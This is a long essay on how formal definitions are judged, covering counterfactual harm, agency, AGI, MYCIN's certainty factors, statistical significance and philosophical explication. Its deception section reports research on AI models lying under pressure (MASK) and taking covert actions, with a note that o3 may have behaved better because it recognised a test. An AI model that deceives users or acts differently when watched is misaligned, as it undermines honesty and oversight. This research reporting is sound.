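At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

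Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and choose the treatment with the highest average value. This can't produce a circular ranking, though the choice of values can put the three options in any order. Their objection is strong against rules that count people harmed and change the baseline with every comparison. It doesn't apply to Richens and colleagues' proposal if the default stays fixed, because U − λh then gives each treatment a single expected value, and ranking treatments by that value can't produce a circle.

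Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that goes beyond their examples. It covers any program whose objective depends only on what it did and what happened, as in ordinary machine learning. Under mild assumptions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the program choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained after the change. For example, a penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would work for the disease above, but it would favor the harmful treatment if treatment 1 became the one that killed people. The theorem uses their definition of harm, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks that doctors should care only about how many patients survive.

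They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. In a model fitted to trial data, lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average benefit. However, the model assumes a particular link between the random parts of a patient's response at different doses, and no trial can check that assumption.

Other statisticians avoid such assumptions by planning for the worst case. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, look for the change in treatment that helps most on average while keeping the greatest possible harm below a limit. When each patient either recovers or doesn't, the solution is to rank groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm. Suppose a new drug raises recovery from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 percentage points against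 40. But the drug could harm up to 15% of the first group and only 5% of the second, since only 5% of the second group fail to recover with it. The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the second group should switch first.

Scauda and colleagues reanalysed a breast cancer trial in this way and found that considering harm may change which treatments researchers should give lower priority in further testing. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that narrows down the possible answers for an expert. Harm occurs when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the software's help, and the method looks for settings that keep average harm below a chosen limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves limits on how much harm an AI system could believe its decisions cause, given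 how it behaves. The counterfactual definition has therefore led to theorems and methods beyond those its test cases required. There is less evidence about how patients fare when doctors follow such rules.

### Can anyone specify harm in advance?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no AI system can contain a complete specification of harm. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how much there is to know about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification captures. Young's central theorem states that

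I(O; I) < H(O),

so the specification always misses something.

The proof assumes that O contains information the specification lacks because O is external to the system, but that is what the theorem was supposed to prove. A city's speed limits are external to a car, yet a programmer can copy them all into its software. If the true classification of harm were a fixed list, a specification could match it exactly and the two quantities would be equal.

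Young's better argument is that people mean different things by "harm". If a doctor can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, people may disagree about which choice does less harm even when they know exactly what will happen to all six. When they disagree, no specification can match everyone's judgement. This supports Young's advice to build systems that recognise their own uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out a hospital choosing one reasonable meaning and programming it.

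### Agents and goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that perfectly blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. This matches the common intuition that the rock isn't trying to block the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test for agency with a mouse that can go left or right on slippery ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left counts as an agent. They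 also proved that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use experiments like this to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those parts are trying to achieve.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer learns.

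By this reasoning, a language model with fixed weights isn't an agent either. Yet if someone tells the model that the "delete" button now saves files, it may start pressing that button to save files. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because people adapt when told about such changes. One could object that the model's rule for turning text into actions has stayed the same and only the text has changed. Whether the model counts as an agent depends on whether the message is treated as an ordinary input or as information about how the world works. The definition doesn't specify which, so the person who draws the causal model has to decide.

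MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For a single decision, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and π_β is the behaviour expected from something that pursues the goal with a degree of competence β. The score measures how much better this hypothesis predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the goal at all.

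A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off also scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. It keeps that score if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, because a system that always does the opposite of what the goal requires is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead. Either way, the score doesn't depend on whether the thermostat would adapt, so the two definitions measure different things.

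A language model's score depends on the goal being assessed. The same model may score highly for winning a chess game and near zero for pleasing its opponent. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method only in small experiments. In 2025 Tom Everitt, who worked on both definitions, and other colleagues measured goal-directedness in language models differently. They used simpler tasks to estimate how well each model could do on a harder one, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short, which suggests that they were not fully using their abilities. This measurement is useful, but it relies on a new definition and does not confirm either of the earlier ones.

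### Deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, including Everitt, defined deception in the same causal framework. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally influences what the listener does, the listener believes the claim, the claim is false, and the speaker doesn't believe it. This excludes honest mistakes and accidental misunderstandings.

One formal definition of deception defines belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. An agent intends a result if it would have been willing to act differently had the result been guaranteed anyway. For example, a weak army might hold its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and stay away. The army would rather retreat if the enemy were certain to stay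 away, so it is holding its position in order to influence the enemy. The definition counts this as deception because the enemy falsely believes that the army is strong.

The definition leads to general results. For example, a speaker can't deceive a listener if nothing the listener does affects the speaker's goals, because then the speaker has no reason to influence the listener. But the definition also has false negatives. If a guide lies to a tourist about the height of a mountain and the tourist never acts on the lie, the tourist has no belief about the height by this standard, so the lie doesn't count as deception.

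It is harder to say what a language model believes. A model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and it may state falsehoods because a user has asked it to play a character. Richard Ren and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a test called MASK. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it would normally say, then gave it a reason to say otherwise, such as a role as a company's publicist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's earlier answers. Larger models answered more factual questions correctly but were not more honest. This definition is much easier to apply than Ward's, but it doesn't require anyone to form a false belief, and it treats a consistent answer as a belief.

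Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, looked for "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. This approach almost entirely avoided the question of belief. Training against covert actions reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was in a test. The study shows that a developer can work on deceptive behaviour without an agreed definition of deception.

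A looser definition causes more trouble for researchers who want to detect deception from a model's internal activity, because they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that such examples don't yet exist, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model is pursuing a strategy or just producing a false sentence. Ward's definition clarifies what evidence researchers would need, but that evidence is still hard to get.

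### General intelligence

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

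Adding up the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a model could reach 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Multiplying the ten scores instead would have given GPT-5 a zero. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice, since neither psychology nor the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" implies that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show what a model lacks.

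François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had argued in 2019 that intelligence isn't skill at all, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience).

The full formula uses the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. Chollet therefore also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

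Language models did poorly on the puzzles for years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a hidden set, or 88% when it used 172 times as much computing. A harder version followed in March 2025, and within a year Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 85% on it, well above the average for people who took the test. Chollet's organisation released a third version in March 2026, in which the player must discover the rules and aim of unfamiliar games. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, but judging by the earlier versions, that figure could go out of date quickly.

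These results don't refute Chollet's definition, because a high score on the puzzles isn't the same as efficient learning. The models had trained on far more text than any person reads, and o3 had also trained on some of the public puzzles. But nobody can calculate the denominator of the formula for a modern model, so we can't use the definition to measure how intelligent one is. In practice, the definition has mainly affected testing. The organisation now publishes the cost of each model's answers alongside its score, and it designs each new version of the test around things that people learn quickly and current models do not.

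OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had commercial consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to change once OpenAI reached AGI. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This test is a very poor measure of intelligence, since an unintelligent product could be profitable enough to pass, but accountants could at least check whether it had been met.

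In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until that happened, or until certain dates, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods. Although both companies had a strong incentive to find a workable definition of AGI, they revised the deal again in April 2026 to rely on dates instead. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032.

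## How does a mistaken definition stay in use?

Researchers can go on using a formal definition for decades after critics explain its flaws. AI researchers used certainty factors in place of probability for more than 15 years after the first published criticism before replacing them. Statistical significance, another attempt to formalize uncertainty, has been criticized for much longer, but researchers in many sciences still use it to decide whether a finding is real.

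### Certainty factors

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning it applied rules collected from specialists. Many of the rules were uncertain. For example, a bacterium that stains in a certain way and grows in clumps is probably Staphylococcus.

Earlier diagnostic programs had used probability. In principle this requires a probability for every combination of findings, and 20 yes-or-no findings have over a million combinations. Programmers usually avoided the problem by assuming that findings are independent among patients with the same disease, which is often false. In 1975 Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, two of MYCIN's developers, proposed certainty factors instead. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence E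 changes an expert's belief in a hypothesis H. For evidence in favour of H, they defined it as

CF = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)].

A factor of 0.6 means that the evidence removes 60% of the remaining doubt. Two pieces of favourable evidence combine by the rule

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂,

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The first piece leaves 40% of the doubt, and the second halves that to 20%.

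The rule goes wrong when the two pieces of evidence have a common source. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster had killed thousands of people. Suppose the radio report has a factor of 0.6 and the newspaper report 0.5. If both repeat one news agency's story, the newspaper report adds no evidence and the total should stay at 0.6. The rule still gives 0.8, because its result depends only on the two numbers.

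Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the certainty factor model, a supposed alternative to probability, was ordinary probability with unstated assumptions. The model's combination rule follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and in the whole population. But these assumptions restrict the factors experts can choose. If one patient in 11 has a disease, a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability from 9% to 73%. A second, independent finding can multiply that probability by at most 1.4, since it can't exceed 100%, and this limits the second factor to about 0.04. Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned any such limit.

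Adams also found that certainty factors can rank diseases in the wrong order. Suppose a patient can have two diseases at once, and the evidence raises the probability of the first from 80% to 90% and that of the second from 20% to 80%. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second disease gets the higher score even though it is less probable.

David Heckerman, then a student of Shortliffe's, showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) that the original definition didn't fit the way MYCIN combined evidence. Suppose a disease has a probability of 40%, and a doctor has one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5. Heckerman calculated that the probability ends at 41% if the doctor applies the definition to the favourable finding first, and at 76% in the opposite order.

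Heckerman therefore redefined the factors using the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If CF = (λ − 1)/λ for favourable evidence, MYCIN's rule agrees exactly with probability theory. For example, factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, and their product, 5, corresponds to 0.8, which is also the result of MYCIN's rule. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when H is true and when H is false. This condition is almost impossible to satisfy with more than two competing diseases. The earlier programs had needed only independence within each disease, so MYCIN's developers had replaced a doubtful assumption with a stronger one that was harder to notice.

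### Why the factors spread

MYCIN's developers already knew about many of these faults. According to their own account, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Shortliffe listed several in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. The memo outlined five alternative models and recommended considering one of them carefully. The team never implemented that model, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making good decisions.

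In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. They rounded every factor to the nearest third and reran ten cases. The list of suspected bacteria changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one, partly because one antibiotic often works against several bacteria. MYCIN also seldom had to combine factors, since a single rule was usually enough to reach a conclusion. The program's success was therefore weak evidence for the combination rule, but the team had little reason to replace that rule while the program worked.

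The team also removed the medical rules from MYCIN to make EMYCIN, which other people could use to build expert systems on any subject. UT Austin's *EMYCIN* describes it as the first widely used tool of its kind. People who used it also got the combination rule, even if their subject lacked the features that made the rule harmless in MYCIN. Software companies adopted certainty factors too, though not always in the same form. *A Comparison of the Manipulation of Certainty Factors by Individuals and Expert System Shells* (Kopcso, Pipino and Rybolt, 1988) reports tests of seven commercial packages, whose results differed from people's judgements and from one another. As late as 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani) described certainty factors as the most popular way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

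### The rivals and the tests

Certainty factors competed with fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory. Fuzzy logic measures how well a vague word applies, so a man 1.80 metres tall might count as "tall" to degree 0.7. Dempster-Shafer theory allows some belief to remain uncommitted. If a witness who is 60% reliable reports a burglary, the theory assigns 0.6 to "burglary" and leaves the other 0.4 undecided, instead of assigning it to "no burglary". In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion point out that fuzzy logic deals with imprecise language, while Dempster-Shafer theory deals with how strongly evidence supports a claim.

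Dempster-Shafer theory can produce the same double counting. If a second witness is 50% reliable, the combined support for a burglary is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as with certainty factors. This is correct only if the witnesses are independent.

Heckerman and colleagues considered several of these methods for Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes that they began in 1983. They rejected fuzzy logic after discovering that specialists disagreed about what the vague words meant. One specialist called a type of cell "rare" if a tissue section contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. The team instead asked four specialists to agree on exact definitions, and the specialists did so without much difficulty.

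Next, the team built a version based on a simplified Dempster-Shafer theory, which satisfied the project's main expert. Then, without telling him, they switched to simple probability with the old assumption that findings are independent within each disease. After a few cases, he exclaimed that the program had become much better.

Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* followed this with a formal test on 24 cases, most of them difficult. Simple probability and a method closely related to certainty factors each chose the best diagnosis, as judged by the expert, in 17 cases, and the Dempster-Shafer version did so in 12. The expert also rated the methods' results, which he saw in random order. Out of 10, probability averaged 8.5, the certainty-factor method 7.3 and the Dempster-Shafer version 0.03. That last score is very poor, but Heckerman admitted that novices had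 designed the Dempster-Shafer version, which ignored any evidence against a disease. The test gives much less reason to prefer probability to certainty factors, since both led to equally good diagnoses.

Defenders of certainty factors had also argued that people find them more natural than probabilities. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*. Sixty volunteers learned to tell whether an imaginary machine was broken from its temperature and pressure readings. The machine was usually broken only if both readings were high. Each volunteer then built a small expert system using one of six methods.

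| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty factors (EMYCIN) | 90% | 31% |
| Simplified probability | 87% | 74% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |

The volunteers who used certainty factors knew as well as the others that one high reading seldom meant a fault, but they chose numbers that were too large. This counts against the claim that the factors are natural. However, volunteers using the probability method had to answer direct questions about every combination of readings, which is easy with two readings but impossible with a hundred.

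### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks made probability practical for larger problems. A network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and an expert supplies only the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In one of Heckerman's examples, a burglary or an earthquake can set off Mr Holmes's alarm, either of two neighbours may phone to report it, and the radio may report an earthquake. A full probability table for these six yes-or-no variables would need 63 numbers, but the network needs 12 because the neighbours' calls depend only on the alarm and the broadcast only on the earthquake.

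The same example shows a mistake that certainty factors could not easily avoid. MYCIN multiplied the factors along a chain of rules. If an earthquake supports "the alarm rang" with a factor of 0.95, and the alarm supports "there was a burglary" with 0.99, then an earthquake supports a burglary with a factor of 0.94. But once the alarm has rung, an earthquake should make a burglary less likely, because it would explain the alarm. In Heckerman's network, the alarm raises the chance of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.9%, and learning of an earthquake lowers it to about 0.05%. A network can also record that two newspapers rely on the same news agency, so their reports don't count twice.

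Judea Pearl and others developed belief networks for AI during the 1980s. Heckerman recalls in his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that the main remaining objection was that nobody had built a successful expert system with probability. Pathfinder and its commercial version, Intellipath, met this objection. The final Pathfinder network covered more than 60 diseases and contained over 14,000 probabilities. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe himself joined Heckerman in concluding that belief networks overcame many of the certainty-factor model's limitations.

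### Statistical significance

The expert preferred simple probability to the method related to certainty factors, and Heckerman called this preference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.07. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. The result would not have counted as significant in most journals, because the usual limit is 0.05.

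Ronald Fisher popularised p-values in 1925 as a graded measure of the evidence against the "null hypothesis" of no effect. He found 5% a convenient threshold, but thought scientists should consider a fact established only if well-designed experiments rarely failed to give a p-value that low. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule for deciding between two hypotheses. Researchers choose in advance the rate of false alarms they will tolerate, such as 5%, and plan an experiment with high power, meaning a high chance of detecting a real effect. The rule limits errors over many experiments but does not measure the evidence in any one of them.

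If a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses, the p-value is 0.035. For 60 heads, it is 0.057. Fisher would have considered these results almost equally strong evidence that the coin is biased. Neyman and Pearson's rule leads to different decisions about them only because a rule needs a cutoff.

From the 1940s, textbooks merged the two approaches, usually without mentioning that their inventors disagreed. Students learned to calculate Fisher's p-value and compare it with a fixed threshold, and often ignored power. Many then treated a single significant result as an established finding, which neither theory justified.

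For example, suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, with 80% power and a 5% limit:

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 900 |
| Significant | 80 | 45 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 (36%) are false. If "significant" is the definition of a real finding, the definition wrongly counts these 45 as real. The 5% limit controls the share of false hypotheses that pass the test. The share of passing hypotheses that are false also depends on power and on how many hypotheses were true to begin with. If half of the hypotheses are true, only 6% of the significant results are false. If 10% are true but power is 20%, the figure is 69%. It rises if researchers try several analyses and report only a significant one.

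Attempts to repeat published experiments suggest that the problem is serious. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported significant results. Only about 36% of the repeats were significant. Later projects replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments and 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, since even a study with 80% power has a one in five chance of missing a real effect. In the example above, about 53% of the 125 findings would be significant again. The psychology result is well below that, though critics objected that some repeats differed from the original experiments.

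### The campaign against the threshold

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) warned that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In 2019 an editorial in one of the association's journals told researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant", and more than 800 people signed a similar appeal in *Nature*. Many readers mistook the editorial for ASA policy, so the association's president appointed a task force to clarify matters. The task force's 2021 statement, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) summarises it, held that significance tests remain valid if people apply and interpret them properly.

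Defenders of statistical significance reasonably argue that a threshold restrains researchers who want to believe their own results. The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015, and a later review found that some of its authors claimed more than their data supported after the ban. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects that retiring significance would leave researchers to make decisions with confidence intervals and some ad hoc methods. But confidence intervals don't necessarily remove the threshold, because checking whether a 95% interval excludes zero is usually the same as applying the 5% rule.

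Other reformers want to keep a threshold but lower it to 0.005. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, this would reduce the expected number of false findings from 45 to 4.5, which is about 5% of all significant results. But studies would need about 70% more participants to keep the same power.

Statisticians have also proposed several replacements. An S-value restates a p-value as a number of coin tosses, so p = 0.05 is about as surprising as four heads in a row. E-values remain valid even if researchers keep checking their data and stop when they like the result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, which reviews the decade from 2016 to 2026, finds that practice has changed less than the guidance.

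### What keeps a definition in place

Software helped keep both definitions in use. EMYCIN supplied the combination rule for certainty factors, and popular statistics programs print p-values automatically, some with stars beside the significant ones. Users have to make an effort to do anything else. Fairness toolkits spread the four-fifths rule in the same way.

Publication rules have mattered much more for statistical significance than for certainty factors. Journals have long preferred significant results, while nobody needed a certainty factor to get a paper accepted. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Researchers who give up significance on their own therefore risk their careers, even if everyone would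 benefit from giving it up together.

A definition is harder to abandon once it is part of law or regulation, because changing it may require a new rule as well as a better argument. European regulators endorsed k-anonymity years after researchers had published attacks on it. American drug regulators have generally expected a drug's main trials to reach the 5% significance level, and courts in discrimination cases have used a similar standard to decide whether chance could explain a disparity. But in 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not ignore reports that its cold remedy had destroyed people's sense of smell merely because the reports were not statistically significant.

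Teaching and practice reinforce each other in keeping the 5% significance threshold in use. The ASA's 2016 statement recounts the statistician George Cobb's remark that colleges teach the threshold because scientists and journals use it, and that scientists use it because they learned it in college.

An impersonal rule is also attractive in itself. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numerical rules most when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a rule makes a decision look less like a personal choice. An editor who rejects a paper because p = 0.2 needn't say that the idea seemed implausible. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described in 1998 how putting different things on a common scale lets people compare them without knowing much about them. A significance test provides such a scale for a drug trial and a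 study of memory. It is convenient in this way even if its users misunderstand what the number means.

Certainty factors had few of these supports. Their users were mostly programmers, who could switch methods without approval from a journal or regulator. They could run the same case through two programs and see which diagnosis an expert preferred, whereas a false finding may go unnoticed for years. Bayesian networks did the same job and could handle shared sources and competing causes too. The market for rule-based expert systems also shrank around 1990, so much of the software that used certainty factors fell out of use anyway.

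Statistical significance has no single replacement. Bayesian methods can give the probability that a hypothesis is true, but only if researchers first state how probable it was before the experiment. The 5% rule lets them avoid that kind of personal judgement. A journal that adopted any of the newer measures would still have to decide which papers to accept, and might set a new threshold.

Geneticists changed the rule for one kind of study. After many reported links between genes and diseases failed to replicate, they lowered the limit for statistical significance in searches of the whole genome to 0.00000005. This is 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in such a search. The stricter limit was workable because research groups pooled their data into very large samples and journals began to require that a second sample confirm each result.

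## How much should a counterexample count against a definition?

A counterexample counts heavily against a definition if it reveals a general flaw, or if someone will search for similar cases. It counts for less if it is rare and the definition is useful elsewhere. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have each argued for parts of this answer, though some philosophers doubt that a formal replacement can settle questions about the everyday concept.

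### Does a precise replacement change the subject?

Carnap wanted formal definitions to replace vague concepts, so he accepted some mismatches between the two. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that many philosophical puzzles are about the vague concepts themselves. One such puzzle is whether bathwater that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really neither. Physicists have replaced "warm" with the exact and fruitful concept of temperature, but knowing that the water is 30 degrees doesn't resolve the puzzle. Strawson compared Carnap's method to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

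Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that Strawson's objection to formal definitions goes beyond the usual complaint that they "change the subject". Strawson thought that solving a puzzle means finding the mistake and explaining why it was tempting. A sceptic may argue that some dreams feel just like waking life, so nobody knows that they are awake. Someone who redefines "know" to avoid this conclusion still hasn't explained why the argument seemed convincing.

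Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but crude. He argued that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts specimens with a microtome, a precision slicer, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to know how ordinary language works.

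Maher gives a better defence. Suppose we want to know whether some ordinary sentence is true. We can write a precise counterpart and prove or disprove it, which helps in three ways:

- Writing the counterpart often shows that the original sentence was ambiguous or incomplete.
- If the formal concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, they will probably match here too.
- We can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us.

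Maher's example is a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod that seeing a black crow makes "all crows are black" more probable. Anyone who tries to formalise this soon notices that it depends on what else we know, and I. J. Good showed in 1967 that background knowledge can even reverse the effect. Suppose we know that our world has a million birds that aren't crows, plus either 100 crows, all black, or 1,000 black crows and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black crow in the second world. If the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, seeing that the bird is a black crow lowers the probability that all crows are black from 50% to about 9%.

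The remaining question is whether Nicod's claim is true when we have no background knowledge. Maher defined a formal version of "confirms", proved that the claim is false for it even then, and found that the proof still made sense in ordinary words. His argument relies partly on how well the formal concept has done in other cases. A counterexample weakens that record and should make us most cautious about questions similar to the counterexample.

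However, a definition with no counterexamples might not teach us anything. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that Carnap's demands for similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A formal definition has to resemble the everyday concept to be about the same thing, but it can reveal something new only if it differs. One of their examples is Aristotle's logic. Greek debaters used many kinds of argument, including analogy and generalising from examples. Aristotle first narrowed these to arguments whose conclusions must be true if their premises are. He then built a formal system for arguments with two premises of forms such as "All A are B". Each step excluded more of the arguments people used and made the theory more exact.

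An argument from analogy is therefore a false negative of Aristotle's definition, but excluding such arguments helped make the theory possible. Dutilh Novaes and Reck still think similarity to the old concept matters, because the new one has to serve enough of its purposes.

### When a theory may overrule an intuition

Philosophers often treat a single counterexample as fatal to a definition. Many defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In a simpler case of the same kind, a woman looks at a clock that stopped at three, and by luck it is three o'clock. Her belief about the time is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the time.

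*What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) argues that philosophers may have given up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief too quickly. Utilitarianism implies that it can be right to punish an innocent person, and philosophers count this against the theory but don't treat it as an immediate refutation. By contrast, *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* describes a strong norm in the theory of knowledge that theories must stay close to people's verdicts on particular cases.

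Weatherson proposes judging a definition on four grounds: how many intuitions it contradicts and how strong they are, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out something theoretically important, and how simple it is. A definition's success on the other three grounds can justify rejecting some intuitions. For example, people who intuitively classed whales as fish were wrong about which similarities between animals mattered most.

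A counterexample also counts for less if we can explain away the intuition behind it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work on conversation suggests that it is voluntary, but that saying so sounds odd because people usually call an action voluntary only when something about it seems wrong.

This approach resembles fitting a curve to noisy measurements. A curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, so a simpler curve that misses a few points may be closer to the truth. But if all the misses are on the same side, the curve probably has the wrong shape.

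Weatherson ends with an objection of that kind from Peter Klein. The stopped clock case may show that "justified true belief" covers two different things: beliefs that are in some sense justified because they are true, and beliefs that are both justified and true only by coincidence. If so, the definition is less natural than it looked and loses the main advantage that was supposed to outweigh the intuition. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defence and concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

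Klein's objection suggests a way to sort the counterexamples to definitions of actual causes. The bodyguard's antidote and the forest fire share the same equations, so the pair counts against any definition that relies only on the equations. A strange result for one complicated vote is weaker evidence, unless someone can explain what produced it.

### What mathematicians did with strange polyhedra

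In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that for familiar solids with flat faces,

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Imre Lakatos used the later history of this formula in *Proofs and Refutations*, published in the 1960s, to show how mathematicians respond to counterexamples.

One counterexample is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces gives 4. Another is a picture frame whose four pieces meet at diagonal joints. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the formula gives 0.

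The simplest response is to abandon the formula. Lakatos described several others:

- Monster-barring changes the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the awkward solid. Someone might say that a polyhedron must have a single connected surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra.
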